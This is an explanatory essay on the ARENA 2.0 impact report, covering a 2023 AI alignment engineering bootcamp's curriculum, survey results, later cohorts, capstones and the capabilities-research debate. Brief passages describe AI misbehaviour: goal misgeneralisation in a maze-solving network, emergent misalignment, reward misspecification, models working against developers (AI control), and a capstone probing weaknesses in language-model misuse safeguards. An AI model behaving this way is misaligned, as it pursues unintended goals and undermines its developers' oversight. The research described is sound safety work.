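# The ARENA 2.0 Impact Report: What a 2023 AI Alignment Engineering Bootcamp Measured and Learned

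## The course and what the report set out to measure

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a full-time London course in machine-learning engineering, the practical work of building, training and running neural networks. It is for people who want to work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, or on AI safety more broadly. Callum McDougall founded it and later did interpretability research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The second cohort, ARENA 2.0, took the course from 22 May to 30 June 2023. By mid-2026 ARENA had completed eight runs and was taking applications for a ninth.

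Kathryn O'Rourke and McDougall's *ARENA 2.0* is an impact report, the organisers' own assessment of whether the second cohort's course did what they hoped. They posted it about three months after the course finished on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites that many people in AI safety read. The EA Forum lists the date as 26 September 2023. By then, the organisers already intended to run the course again.

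### Why people wanted such a course

O'Rourke and McDougall call hands-on engineering experience "a massive bottleneck for starting a career in AI safety". They argue that universities lag well behind current practice, and participants told them that their undergraduate courses had not covered transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. People who study alone often struggle and lack resources. This testimony comes from people who had sought out a bootcamp, so it is a weak guide to what employers were short of, though there is better evidence that people wanted the training.

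Much of that evidence comes from Redwood Research, an alignment research organisation in Berkeley, which ran the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in 2022. According to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (2022), 28 people attended the first run in January, and many more applied than Redwood could take. Participants spent about eight hours a day programming in pairs, implementing small pieces of machine-learning systems from scratch. Redwood thought people learn faster when they find out within minutes whether their code works than when they read papers or try to reproduce a whole paper at once.

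Little of MLAB's main curriculum was about alignment itself, which surprised some participants. Redwood reasoned that alignment research on machine-learning systems takes basically the same skills as understanding those systems in general, so students might as well study the systems first and apply the knowledge later. ARENA adopted much of this design. It also inherited the problem that the same skills are useful for capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful rather than safer.

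Redwood Research ran MLAB again in August 2022 and then had no plans for a third. McDougall attended that second bootcamp, then left a job to work on alignment full-time. The first ARENA followed within months, with only five full-time participants. *ARENA-work*, Cody Rushing's public folder of exercises, dates a virtual version of the programme to October–December 2022, which fits McDougall's remark in autumn 2023 that the first run was about a year old.

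### Six weeks in London

In April 2023 ARENA advertised the second run and expected to take 15 to 25 people. Applicants filled in a form designed to take about 20 minutes, took a coding test, and then had a video interview about their background and interest in AI safety. The organisers wanted strong programmers who knew Python, had roughly a year of university-level applied mathematics and cared about AI going well. These were guidelines, and the organisers encouraged people who were unsure to apply.

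In a comment under the report, McDougall said the organisers had selected strongly for people who already knew something about alignment, especially at the screening and interview stages. That was sensible for a course meant to prepare people for one field, but it makes the results harder to judge, because good outcomes may come from whom the course admitted rather than what it taught (a selection effect). One remedy is to track applicants who narrowly missed admission, but O'Rourke and McDougall report nothing about them. They also don't say how many people applied or enrolled, and without an enrolment figure readers can't calculate the exit survey's response rate.

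ARENA planned to pay each participant a stipend of about $3,000 to $4,500 for the six weeks, enough to cover accommodation. It also offered to reimburse reasonable travel costs and provide lunch and dinner at the office. At least some of the programme's money came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker whose focus areas include risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy recommended $223,569 for Conjecture, a London AI safety company that was to host the programme. A second grant, of $146,165, went to the organisation AI Safety Support. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support* (2023) dates that grant to May 2023. Another Open Philanthropy grant gave ARENA $18,800. The grant announcements do not specify a cohort, and O'Rourke and McDougall say only that the course was "quite expensive to run", so a cost per participant would be guesswork.

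The course took place in a WeWork office at Moorgate that the organisers shared with the London scholars of SERI MATS (now MATS), a programme in which newer researchers work on alignment under a mentor. ARENA expected the overlap between the two programmes to give participants a better idea of what AI safety work is like in practice and to prompt useful discussion of different research agendas. The two groups often held joint talks and discussions.

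Weekdays normally ran from nine to five. Participants usually did some short reading in the morning, then worked through structured exercises in pairs, sharing the same code, with teaching assistants on hand. As the course went on, some chapters moved into more open-ended projects, and the hours were more flexible on those days. O'Rourke and McDougall say they aimed to set aside at least 240 hours for each participant, which equals six five-day weeks of eight-hour days.

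### What the participants studied

O'Rourke and McDougall built the curriculum from MLAB, feedback on the first ARENA, and researcher Jacob Hilton's deep learning curriculum, a challenging course of papers and exercises on topics relevant to aligning large language models. They list four taught chapters totalling 24 days. The April plan had given transformers one more day and reinforcement learning one fewer, and set aside six days at the end for projects.

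**Prerequisites (5 days).** A neural network is a long chain of simple numerical operations containing many adjustable numbers, its weights. To train one, a programmer runs it on examples and computes a loss L, a number that is larger the worse the output is. Each weight w then moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Backpropagation computes ∂L/∂w for every weight in one pass, starting from the loss and applying the chain rule of calculus backwards through the operations. ARENA's course repository shows that participants wrote their own backpropagation code. They also built the filtering operations that image networks use, assembled a well-known image network, loaded existing weights into it and trained it further on a classification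 task.

**Transformers and mechanistic interpretability (8 days).** Participants built a GPT-style language model from scratch and generated text with it. Such a model predicts the next fragment of a text from the fragments before it, using attention layers that let each position draw on information from earlier ones. Participants then studied mechanistic interpretability, in which researchers try to work out what computations a trained network carries out.

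In one exercise, participants looked for "induction heads" in a small two-layer model. These are attention components that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the odds that the word that followed it will come next. Another exercise used GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, which tends to continue a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Participants traced the components that produce this answer. They could also replicate results by the AI company Anthropic on superposition, the way a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. Only the first four days of the chapter were compulsory. For the other four, participants chose from the remaining exercises or worked on something of their own choosing. Much of the material came from open-source work by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, including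 TransformerLens, a library for inspecting the internals of language models.

**Reinforcement learning (7 days).** In reinforcement learning (RL), a system acts in an environment, receives rewards, and adjusts its behavior to collect more reward. The chapter began with the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying new machines against playing the best one so far. It then covered tabular methods, which keep a table of estimated values for each action in each situation and become unmanageable when there are too many situations to list. A Deep Q-Network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that estimates the values. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) directly adjusts how the system chooses actions and limits how much a single update can change this. Participants implemented DQN and PPO on CartPole,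 a simple game of balancing a pole on a moving cart.

The chapter ended with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward is based on human judgements of a model's outputs. RLHF was by then a standard way to turn a raw language model into an assistant, so it was probably the part of the chapter closest to alignment practice.

**Training at Scale (4 days).** Large models need many processors at once, which can divide the work in several ways. In data parallelism, each processor holds a full copy of the model and handles different examples, then they combine their updates. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across processors, and pipeline parallelism gives each processor a different set of consecutive layers. Participants wrote distributed training code and practised quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster. They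 also used ready-made libraries that automate much of the process, and some participants criticised that choice in the exit survey.

Participants finished the course with a capstone, an independent project related to the material, which ARENA recognised some might continue after the end date. O'Rourke and McDougall saw the capstone as both practice at research for participants and a source of evidence for the organisers besides questionnaires, since nobody can finish an unsupervised project by following pre-written steps.

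### Three goals and the evidence for each

O'Rourke and McDougall set three goals for the course: to teach machine-learning skills relevant to alignment research, to motivate people to work in alignment and help them enter the field, and to help participants form their own views of the research agendas. They call the last goal "improving inside views". An inside view is an opinion that someone has reasoned through personally rather than adopted from people they trust.

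The main evidence on technical skills is the exit survey, in which participants rated each chapter from 1 to 10 on matters such as how intellectually challenging and well structured it was. They also wrote what they had most hoped to learn and how well they had learned it. The other evidence is the capstone projects, and O'Rourke and McDougall describe a sample of those that impressed them most. That sample can show how good the best work was, but not what a typical participant could do.

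The ARENA 2.0 Impact Report concedes that it is hard to measure what would have happened to the same people without the course. Other programmes and online materials cover similar ground, and capable, motivated applicants might have learned much of it anyway. The survey therefore asked participants whether they could have learned each chapter's material without ARENA. They were well placed to know how stuck they had been before the course, but they had not seen how they would have done without it either.

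The organisers had asked applicants what would most help their careers, and they turned the more common answers into survey statements. Participants then marked how far they agreed with each statement, for example that they now had more valuable connections in the field. O'Rourke and McDougall say they tried to design this part of the survey to avoid subjective self-reporting. Agreement with a statement is still a self-report, but tying the questions to aims that applicants had stated in advance is better than asking whether they found the course useful. The application answers record goals, but the report has no measurement of skill from before the course to compare with a later one. The coding test at admission might have served as a baseline if participants had sat a similar test at the end.

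The career evidence also includes participants' stated next steps, approaches from recruiters at AI companies, and jobs. O'Rourke and McDougall planned to contact participants after about six months to ask whether ARENA had helped them get hired and whether they were using the skills and contacts they gained there, but they published the report before then. Many participants were undergraduates who would not be looking for full-time work for at least a year or two, so the report's job figures could only be early and partial.

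The third goal has the least evidence. Reading groups, talks by researchers, project work and informal conversation were meant to sharpen participants' views, and the survey asked how they had changed their minds. O'Rourke and McDougall acknowledge that success is difficult to measure because there is no "correct" belief to test against. They include a section on whether they succeeded for each of the other two goals, but for this one they go straight from how they measured it to what they would do differently.

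## The exit survey and the changes it led to

### How participants rated the chapters

Participants liked the chapter on transformers and interpretability best. O'Rourke and McDougall give median scores out of 10 for how challenging and how well structured each of the three later chapters was. A median of 9 means that at least half of those who answered gave a 9 or a 10. For two of the chapters, they also give a score for whether participants could have learned the material without ARENA.

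| Chapter | Intellectually challenging | Well-structured material | Could not have learned it without ARENA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers and mechanistic interpretability | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 6 | no figure given |
| Training at Scale | 7 | 5 | 8 |

The ARENA 2.0 Impact Report gives a chart but no summary figure for the Prerequisites chapter. It describes ratings as dropping off in the last two chapters, so Prerequisites presumably scored higher than those two. A 7 for challenge suggests that participants found reinforcement learning and Training at Scale reasonably demanding, while the low scores were for the material's coherence.

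In their written answers, some participants said they had come to learn about the transformer architecture or tools for inspecting models. Others named RLHF or Slurm, a program that distributes jobs across a cluster of computers. Most said they had learned what they set out to learn. The exceptions had wanted to learn Training at Scale or RLHF, and felt they had learned a little but not deeply. They would have preferred to build things from first principles, because the ready-made libraries hid the details they needed to understand what was happening.

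### Five statements about careers

The five statements that the organisers drew from applicants' career goals produced these answers:

| Statement | Strongly agree | Agree | Neutral | Disagree | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have more valuable connections in the alignment field | 13 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| I am more confident that I am a good fit for the field | 5 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 16 |
| I have gained practical skills I would need in my ideal job | 14 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16 |
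| After my capstone, I have a clearer idea of independent research and feel better prepared for it | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 15 |
| I have learned more about the subjects that were holding back my career plans | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 16 |

A chart of overall ratings in O'Rourke and McDougall's appendix also has 16 responses. They give no response rate, and this count is the closest they come to giving a cohort size. ARENA had expected 15 to 25 participants. If between 16 and 25 people took the course, the response rate was between 64% and 100%.

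This matters more for some results than for others. If 25 people enrolled and the nine who didn't answer would have agreed with none of the statements, agreement on fit would fall from 75% (12 of 16) to 48% (12 of 25), while agreement on practical skills would still be 64%. This worst case is probably much too gloomy, since people who have just spent six weeks in the same office are easy to survey. Still, the enrolment figure would have removed the need to guess.

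Even taken at face value, the 16 answers show a less clear gain in participants' confidence that they were a good fit than in their connections or skills. Only 5 people strongly agreed that this confidence had grown, compared with 13 for connections and 14 for skills. One possible reason is that the organisers had favoured applicants who already knew something about alignment. Someone who arrives sure of belonging in the field can't become much surer, so they would answer "neutral".

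Alternatively, the course may have given some people doubts, which needn't count as a failure. In its report on the fourth cohort, ARENA argued that a course is a comparatively cheap way for people to test their fit for technical work, so it expects a few to come away less confident. A commenter replied that five weeks with all expenses paid is not a particularly cheap test. Both points are reasonable, but neither does much to explain the 2023 answers, because O'Rourke and McDougall don't report how confident participants were at the start.

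Four of the 16 did not agree that they had learned more about the subjects holding them back. They may be the same people who wanted more from Training at Scale or RLHF, but the organisers published only totals, so outsiders cannot check this.

### The missing result for the third goal

In their opening summary, O'Rourke and McDougall judge that all three goals were "successfully achieved overall", but they give no results for the third, which was to help participants form their own views of research agendas. The survey asked participants about changes of mind, but they published only the changes in career plans. Even without a correct belief to score answers against, they could have reported how many people changed their minds and about what.

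O'Rourke and McDougall's comments on the third goal are mostly critical. Reading groups and talks were less organised than they had wanted, and lacked a clear idea of what to discuss or how to connect it to the exercises. Mechanistic interpretability also took up a very large share of the time spent on alignment agendas. They had good reasons to focus on it, since newcomers can do interpretability research without much prior knowledge or computing power, they find out quickly whether an idea works, and there are many open problems. But they also suspected a circular effect, in which interpretability is popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA produce so much teaching material on it. A participant who has worked through one agenda in depth and only heard talks about the others will struggle to compare them. On this evidence, the course seems to have served its third goal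 least well, and the opening summary is too generous.

By the fourth cohort, in autumn 2024, the goal was no longer on ARENA's list. From then on, its four criteria were finding strong participants, teaching them skills, integrating them into the AI safety community and speeding up their careers. Integration differs from independent judgement, because someone can absorb a community's opinions without having reasoned through any of them.

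### Why two chapters fell behind

The organisers accepted the participants' complaint about libraries as one explanation for the weaker chapters, and said they would have people implement more from scratch. They also thought that much of the drop in ratings came from material they had tested less on users, and planned to ask specialists for more feedback.

The lack of testing is easy to believe because ARENA was still looking for people to help design parts of the reinforcement learning and Training at Scale chapters in its April 2023 call for applicants, about a month before the course began. That left little time to try the exercises out on anyone. The interpretability chapter, however, could draw on Neel Nanda's existing open-source material.

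There are other possible explanations. The weaker chapters came later, when people may have been tired, and many participants had probably come for interpretability. Later cohorts give some reason to doubt both. When ARENA swapped the order of two later weeks in 2025, it saw no substantial difference in how participants engaged with them. By mid-2026, according to ARENA, reinforcement learning was almost as popular as interpretability, with 8 of 26 participants naming it as their favourite part and 9 naming interpretability. So the problem in 2023 was probably the exercises rather than the subject. New material had a similar problem in 2024, when bugs in the code were the most common complaint about a week ARENA was teaching for the first time.

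It is harder to tell whether the organisers followed through on building from scratch. PyTorch Lightning, a library that automates much of the training process, was among the advertised topics for the first week in 2023 but not in 2024. However, later reinforcement learning weeks included Hugging Face, whose libraries supply ready-made models and training tools. Researchers use such libraries every day, so a sensible course would probably teach students to build things by hand first and then to use the libraries.

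### Dropping a chapter that was hard to replace

O'Rourke and McDougall decided to drop Training at Scale as a chapter and move its most important parts elsewhere. This is their most debatable decision. Participants gave the chapter the lowest score for structure, but they rated it equal to interpretability as something they could not otherwise have learned. A course that wants to make a difference has good reason to teach what people can't learn alone. The chapter's structure could be fixed, but individuals can't easily arrange practice on many processors because someone has to pay for the machines.

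The case for dropping the Training at Scale chapter is that, although the subject may be hard to learn elsewhere, the people who had most wanted it said they learned only a little. Rebuilding the chapter would have required specialists, whom the organisers were still looking for in April. They also had to cut ten teaching days because the next course would be two weeks shorter. Given those limits, dropping the chapter was defensible, but its high score for being irreplaceable was a reason to repair it if they could.

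ARENA seems to have kept little of the material. In November 2023, it repeated that it would keep some aspects of the chapter, but the topics it advertised for the third cohort don't include graphics processors, distributed computing or the different kinds of parallelism, which had been the chapter's advertised topics. Those lists were not exhaustive, so some of the material may have remained in other exercises. The topics listed for the fourth and eighth cohorts don't include these subjects either.

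### A shorter and cheaper third cohort

ARENA announced the third cohort on 7 November 2023 and planned to run it from 8 January to 2 February 2024. The table compares the second cohort's course with that plan and with the structure of the five cohorts that followed, up to mid-2026. The figure of six project days for 2023 comes from the April plan.

| | Second cohort (2023) | Third cohort, as planned (2024) | Fourth to eighth cohorts (2024–2026) |
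|---|---|---|---|
| Total length | 6 weeks | 4 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Prerequisites | 5 days | 5 days, optional | 1 week, optional |
| Transformers and interpretability | 8 days | 5 days | 1 week |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 days | 5 days | 1 week |
| Training at Scale | 4 days | no chapter | no chapter |
| Evaluations | none | none | 1 week |
| Final projects | 6 days, capstones | 5 days, paper replications | 1 week, capstones |

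The cut from six weeks to four was more likely made to save money than in response to the survey, since O'Rourke and McDougall report no complaints about length. They thought they could capture most of the course's value "on a much tighter budget", and their plans to save money included moving to the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), a shared office for AI safety organisations, where each desk would cost less.

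Some of the savings came from reducing financial support for participants. For the second cohort, ARENA had planned a stipend of $500 to $750 a week plus travel costs. For the third, it offered no stipend but provided £1,000 towards housing, £500 towards travel, and up to £500 more for anyone who needed help with a visa. It still covered meals. The housing money works out at £250 a week, roughly $320 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used for a grant to ARENA in the same period. In April, ARENA had said it hoped money would not keep promising candidates away. Without a stipend, a month in London is harder for anyone who can't go without a salary, although a four-week course requires less time off than a six-week one.

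The available grant figures are consistent with a cheaper course. Open Philanthropy recommended £100,000 (about $127,000) for ARENA, apparently in November 2023. Two larger grants from earlier that year totaled about $370,000. If those paid for the second cohort and the £100,000 paid for the third, which is only a guess, the budget fell by about two-thirds. But the third cohort was also small, with 11 people attending in person out of an expected 10 to 15.

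ARENA planned to reach another 20 to 40 people through a full-time virtual programme. In April it had doubted that remote study would offer a comparable experience and promised no support for it. Since then, a Slack group for people studying the material had grown to over 300 members, and the website with the exercises had drawn more than 2,800 unique visitors. O'Rourke and McDougall admitted that good online material makes an in-person course slightly less valuable. But they argued that teaching in person is one of the quickest ways to find problems with the exercises, which also benefits everyone who later studies online. The poor ratings for the less-tested chapters provide some support for that argument.

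### Broader content and closer reading

ARENA promised a "much more extensive" chapter on transformers and interpretability for the third cohort, though it planned to spend five days on it instead of eight. The extra material gave participants more to choose from. It included steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal activity to change its behavior, and methods for finding what a model represents as true regardless of what it outputs. These go beyond interpretability in the strict sense, because the aim can be to control a model as well as understand it.

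This only partly answered the worry about balance. Transformers and interpretability had taken up 8 of the 24 taught days in 2023 and took up 5 of 15 in the new plan, a third in both cases. O'Rourke and McDougall had also wanted more on other agendas, such as adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs chosen to make it fail, and scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks that people can't easily check. They held back from writing full chapters on such subjects for the third cohort because they wanted to work with experts, and because good public teaching material might also help capabilities research. Participants could still pick a paper on one of these subjects to replicate at the end.

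The switch to paper replications seems odd because the capstones had "significantly exceeded" the organisers' expectations, and O'Rourke and McDougall don't explain it directly. They wanted more standard requirements for final projects so that they could judge depth of understanding, originality, teamwork, clarity and code quality. Replications make most of these easier to judge, because participants' results can be compared with the original paper's. But they are a poor test of originality, and they don't let participants choose their own question, which is a large part of independent research. ARENA did agree to support other well-defined projects for participants who were keen on them.

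The organisers matched each week's reading group material to the exercises. While participants implemented RLHF, for example, they would discuss reward misspecification, where the reward fails to capture what the designers actually want. They would also read about iterated distillation and amplification, a proposal for building a capable system in steps by training each new model to imitate a person working with the help of earlier ones. This was a direct response to the weakness O'Rourke and McDougall had identified in the third goal. It also gave participants a reason to care about the reading, since they would be implementing the method whose problems they were reading about.

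### What later cohorts kept and reversed

Capstones were back by September 2024, when the fourth cohort spent its final week on them, and ARENA has kept them since. ARENA does not mention their return in its list of the main changes between the third and fourth cohorts. The third cohort's projects may have been closer to capstones than planned, or ARENA may not have thought the difference worth listing.

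ARENA also added a week on evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do and how it tends to behave, in the fourth cohort. O'Rourke and McDougall had named the subject in 2023 as a good fit for a coding bootcamp. A year later, ARENA considered it a crucial field of AI safety and knew of no high-quality teaching materials on it. The extra week lengthened the course from four weeks to five, still one week shorter than the original. In the sixth cohort, 8 of the 27 participants found the course too short, and many of them wanted a second week of interpretability or longer capstones, but ARENA kept it at five weeks.

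ARENA took longer to add other research agendas, and made its biggest expansion of the material only after the seventh cohort finished in February 2026. It describes a new chapter on alignment science, with exercises on topics such as emergent misalignment, in which narrow training makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. It also planned new material on AI control, the design of safeguards that should hold even if a model is working against its developers. In mid-2026, scalable oversight, which O'Rourke and McDougall had wanted to cover in 2023, was still among the topics that participants most often asked ARENA to add.

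ARENA's savings on stipends lasted longer than its savings on housing. It still paid no stipends in 2024, and gave this as one reason each extra participant cost relatively little. Open Philanthropy announced a grant of £245,895 in *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024). A commenter took this to be the fourth cohort's funding, which would be about £7,450 for each of the 33 participants, but the announcement does not name a cohort.

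Some of those participants said that maintenance problems in their accommodation or long journeys to the office affected their learning. ARENA raised its housing budget for the fifth cohort and visited each property in advance. It housed the whole seventh cohort in one building near the office, which cost slightly more, and participants were very positive about it. The eighth cohort's building was a 40-minute commute from the office and had no air conditioning during a series of heatwaves, so ARENA decided to require cooling and a shorter commute in future summers.

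## Projects, career moves and the worry about capabilities research

### Three projects on the insides of neural networks

O'Rourke and McDougall picked out four capstones as particularly impressive, and three of them examined what happens inside a trained network.

One participant, Jan Betley, studied goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that performed well in training pursues the wrong goal in new situations. Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained a network to steer a mouse to cheese in mazes where the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes found it and sometimes went to the top-right corner instead. In *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze-solving policy network* (2023), Betley looked for the parts of the network responsible.

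Betley built two mazes that differed by a single wall, so that the route to the cheese went up in one and right in the other. Any part of the network that distinguished the two routes had to respond differently to the two mazes. One part that responded very differently was channel 121, a grid of numbers near the network's output. Its numbers added up to 36.7 when the route went up and 1.9 when it went right.

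When the cheese was in its usual area, a total above 30 meant that the way to it was almost certainly up. When the cheese was elsewhere and the total was high, the mouse still went up about 95% of the time, though this usually took it away from the cheese. Channel 73 worked the same way for "right". When the cheese was outside its usual area and this channel's total was high, the mouse went right in 98% of mazes, but the cheese was in that direction in only 33%. Betley measured this at the junction where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. The network's last layers seemed to use the signals as before, but the signals now often pointed to the corner.

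That was only a correlation, so Betley set channel 121 to zero and ran the mouse through 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The success rate rose from 40% to 52%, which is good evidence that the channel helps cause the behavior. Zeroing the channel isn't a general fix, because Betley had chosen mazes where going up was rarely useful. The experiment also doesn't explain why the channel points to the corner. Betley called the work "nothing groundbreaking", which seems fair, but it is careful research for someone at the end of a six-week course.

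Two other participants built a tool for tracing how a language model moves information from one part of a text to another, which they describe in *Understanding the Information Flow inside Large Language Models* (2023). They tried it first on the sentence about Mary and John from the interpretability exercises, because researchers already knew the main steps by which GPT-2 small completes it. The tool blocks attention between two words and measures the change in

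D = score("Mary") − score("John")

where each score is the model's raw preference for that name as the next word. If D falls, the blocked connection was helping the model to choose Mary. Earlier research had led the pair to expect five helpful connections, and four were among the ten strongest that the tool found. However, some of the others made no sense, and the pair suspected that blocking attention sometimes just broke the model. They got a cleaner result by feeding in information from a similar sentence with different names, but a suitable substitute is hard to write for a long text.

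They then gave a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, a page of Python code in which it had to choose the variable of the right type. Some of the strongest connections ran directly from the relevant definitions to the position where the model had to answer. This suggested that the model gathers information about a definition near the end of that definition, and that no single word matters much. The pair presented both ideas as hypotheses, since they had built the tool in a week and tried this task on one long prompt.

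The third project looked for "truth directions" in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. The usual method is to train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and estimates whether a statement is true:

p(true) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of numbers that makes up the activity, w is the direction the probe learns, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on statements it wasn't trained on, w carries information related to truth, though it may reflect something that only tends to accompany truth. O'Rourke and McDougall give no results for this project and don't link to a write-up.

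The fourth project examined weaknesses in language models' safeguards against misuse.

### What the projects add to the ratings

Outsiders can check a write-up in ways they can't check a rating of 9 out of 10. After finding a correlation, Betley ran an experiment that could have shown it was meaningless. The information-flow pair tested their tool on a case with a known answer before using it on an unknown one, and they reported the results they couldn't explain. A participant could finish every ordinary exercise without showing these research habits. In *A Proposal for a Better ARENA*, a research manager at MATS similarly argues that the exercises typically have one correct answer and ready-made tests, while real research requires decisions under uncertainty.

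Three of the four projects had mentors, and the idea for the information-flow tool came from its mentor, Alexandre Variengien. Betley used a toolset that other researchers had built for the same maze network, and thought the project probably wouldn't have happened without it. Most newcomers to research get this kind of help, but it means the projects are better evidence that participants could carry out an idea than that they could come up with one.

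They are also weak evidence about how much anyone improved. According to MATS's profile page *Jan Betley*, Betley had worked as a software developer for over a decade before moving to AI safety in 2023. Little of Betley's programming skill can have come from six weeks in London, although the interpretability methods may well have been new.

The organisers also don't say how many projects there were or how the weakest turned out, so their four favourites can't be taken as representative. McDougall commented that about three months after the course, nearly a majority of participants were still working on some form of their capstone. This is more informative about the whole cohort, and it suggests that many of the projects had made progress, because people rarely continue with projects that aren't working.

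O'Rourke and McDougall set out five criteria for future projects, including teamwork and clear, replicable results. If the organisers published marks for every project against these criteria, readers could see the full range of quality as well as the best work. But the organisers proposed no scale and didn't say who would do the marking. Outside markers would be better, since the organisers have an interest in high scores. The teamwork criterion would also need adjusting for people like Betley who work alone.

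### Early jobs and changed plans

By September 2023, one participant had a job on what O'Rourke and McDougall call OpenAI's "DC Evals team" ("DC" probably stands for "dangerous capabilities"). Another had reached the final rounds for a research engineering job at DeepMind. Multiple participants had gone on to a summer research fellowship run by ERA in Cambridge. O'Rourke and McDougall call the hire and the DeepMind interviews "somewhat strong positive evidence" of success. That seems generous for two people, and it's also unclear how much credit the course deserves.

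The ARENA 2.0 Impact Report also uses these two cases to argue that there are enough jobs in technical alignment to justify the course, while acknowledging that positions at the top labs are rare and highly competitive. One hire shows that someone can get a job in the field, but it is little evidence that a whole cohort can. A participant's later comment about funding suggests that some could not.

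Recruiters from OpenAI and Anthropic contacted ARENA directly after the course to ask whether it was excited about any participants. The organisers took this as a sign that they were teaching skills these companies wanted. It probably was, but a weak one, because asking for names takes a recruiter very little effort.

Everyone who answered the question about next steps reported at least one of five plans: returning to a degree, doing a short research fellowship, continuing the capstone, seeking grants for independent research, or applying to AI labs and safety organisations. O'Rourke and McDougall don't say how many people reported each plan, which would have helped because someone returning to university and someone applying for safety jobs are at very different stages.

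The survey also asked about the biggest changes to participants' career plans. Common answers included being more confident in their skills, being more interested in grants for independent research, and realising how much they valued working with other people on alignment. Participants also reported more interest in AI governance, the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. This surprised the organisers, who valued governance highly but had set out to produce technical researchers. They called the result "a bit of an update".

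They responded by considering reading groups on governance papers, speakers from policy, and time to work out which governance agendas they found most promising. This was sensible, since policy work needs people who understand the technology. The result is mixed for the course's goals, because someone who leaves for governance has not become an alignment engineer but may still do useful safety work. It is hard to say whether the shift towards governance was a minor side effect or one of the course's main results without knowing how many people changed their plans.

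The six-month follow-up was due around March 2024, but ARENA does not appear to have published results from it. When ARENA advertised its ninth course, scheduled for October and November 2026, it said that alumni had become safety engineers at Apollo Research and METR, which test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, and at the UK government's AI Security Institute. Others had joined research programmes or started their own safety organisations. These are good outcomes, but an advertisement naturally lists successes, and ARENA didn't give numbers or say which cohorts these people came from.

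Betley's career is the best-documented success from the second cohort. Betley's LessWrong author page, *Jan Betley*, lists no sequel to the maze project, but it lists a February 2025 post on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training leads to bad behavior more broadly. ARENA now covers this topic in its exercises. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the emergent misalignment research by Betley and colleagues appeared in *Nature* in January 2026. Betley also took part in the Astra Fellowship, so this success can't be credited to ARENA alone.

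### The argument about capabilities research

The first commenter on the report wrote, "Sounds like you successfully trained a cohort of potential capabilities researchers". The commenter had only skimmed the report, but the worry was reasonable, since companies that want more powerful models pay well for the skills ARENA taught.

McDougall accepted that the report should have discussed this better, but replied that the organisers had advertised to and selected people who already knew about alignment. All the participants chose a capstone related to alignment, although the organisers hadn't strictly required it. McDougall had also got to know the participants and their plans, and felt confident that few would leave safety work.

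In the survey, participants' median estimate of their chance of pursuing a career in technical AI safety was over 70%. McDougall admitted that such answers might not predict what people would do. Even if each of 16 people did have a 70% chance, we would expect about 11 to enter technical safety and about five to do something else. Those five might go into governance, finance or capabilities research, and the survey figure doesn't show which.

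One commenter argued that people who would prefer safety work may end up in capabilities jobs anyway, because safety work is less stable, pays less and has fewer openings. The commenter added that what people do in the first year is a poor guide to where they will be after two or three, but thought ARENA was choosing its participants well.

McDougall answered by pointing to the five full-time participants from the first cohort, who had all gone on to work that McDougall was excited about. This included internships at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, interpretability work at the research group EleutherAI, and funded independent research. McDougall thought that MLAB, Redwood's bootcamp, had an even higher success rate, and argued that such programmes change people's motivation and connections as well as their skills. McDougall's own experience fits this argument, having moved into alignment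 after MLAB before being ready to apply for full-time jobs in the field. Still, five people are too few to rule out a serious problem in a larger cohort.

A participant in the second cohort wrote that there was "a good chance" of working in capabilities the following year. This person mostly preferred alignment and was applying to several labs, but had been wholly or partly without funding for several months. If that continued, they thought capabilities work would be better than quantitative trading or other jobs outside machine learning. They did not blame the organisers, who they felt had taken reasonable steps, and thought that any course producing competent technical researchers would give some people the skills for capabilities work.

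This comment is the most telling in the exchange because it came from someone ARENA had admitted who still wanted to work on alignment. Choosing motivated people doesn't help much if nobody will pay them. We can't tell from one case how common the problem was, but it suggests that the outcome depended on funders as well as on whom ARENA admitted.

McDougall set a condition for changing position: if check-ins a year later found that "a nontrivial fraction" of participants from either ARENA cohort, or from MLAB, were working in capabilities. McDougall predicted that this was not at all likely. To test the prediction properly, ARENA would need to:

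- record the employer and actual job of everyone who enrolled, since people who had left safety work might be less willing to answer a survey from its organisers
- check again after two or three years, when more of the undergraduates would have jobs
- decide beforehand what share counts as "nontrivial" and what counts as capabilities work
- ask people who left safety work whether money was the reason

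The definition matters because a lab can hire the same engineer to make a model safer or more powerful. O'Rourke and McDougall said they would regard a high number of hires by "highly competitive labs" as a success. An evaluations job at OpenAI is probably safety work, but a general engineering job there could count as a success on that measure and a failure on McDougall's own.

ARENA still takes the concern seriously. Its report on the seventh cohort lists an applicant's likelihood of pursuing AI safety "rather than general AI development" as a primary selection criterion, alongside technical ability.

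### The people ARENA did not select

Selection can't help with people who use the free materials, because anyone can study them. By September 2023, the 300-odd members of the Slack group and the 2,800 visitors to the exercise website far outnumbered the people the course had taught. Neel Nanda and Chris Olah, both prominent interpretability researchers, had shared the materials on Twitter.

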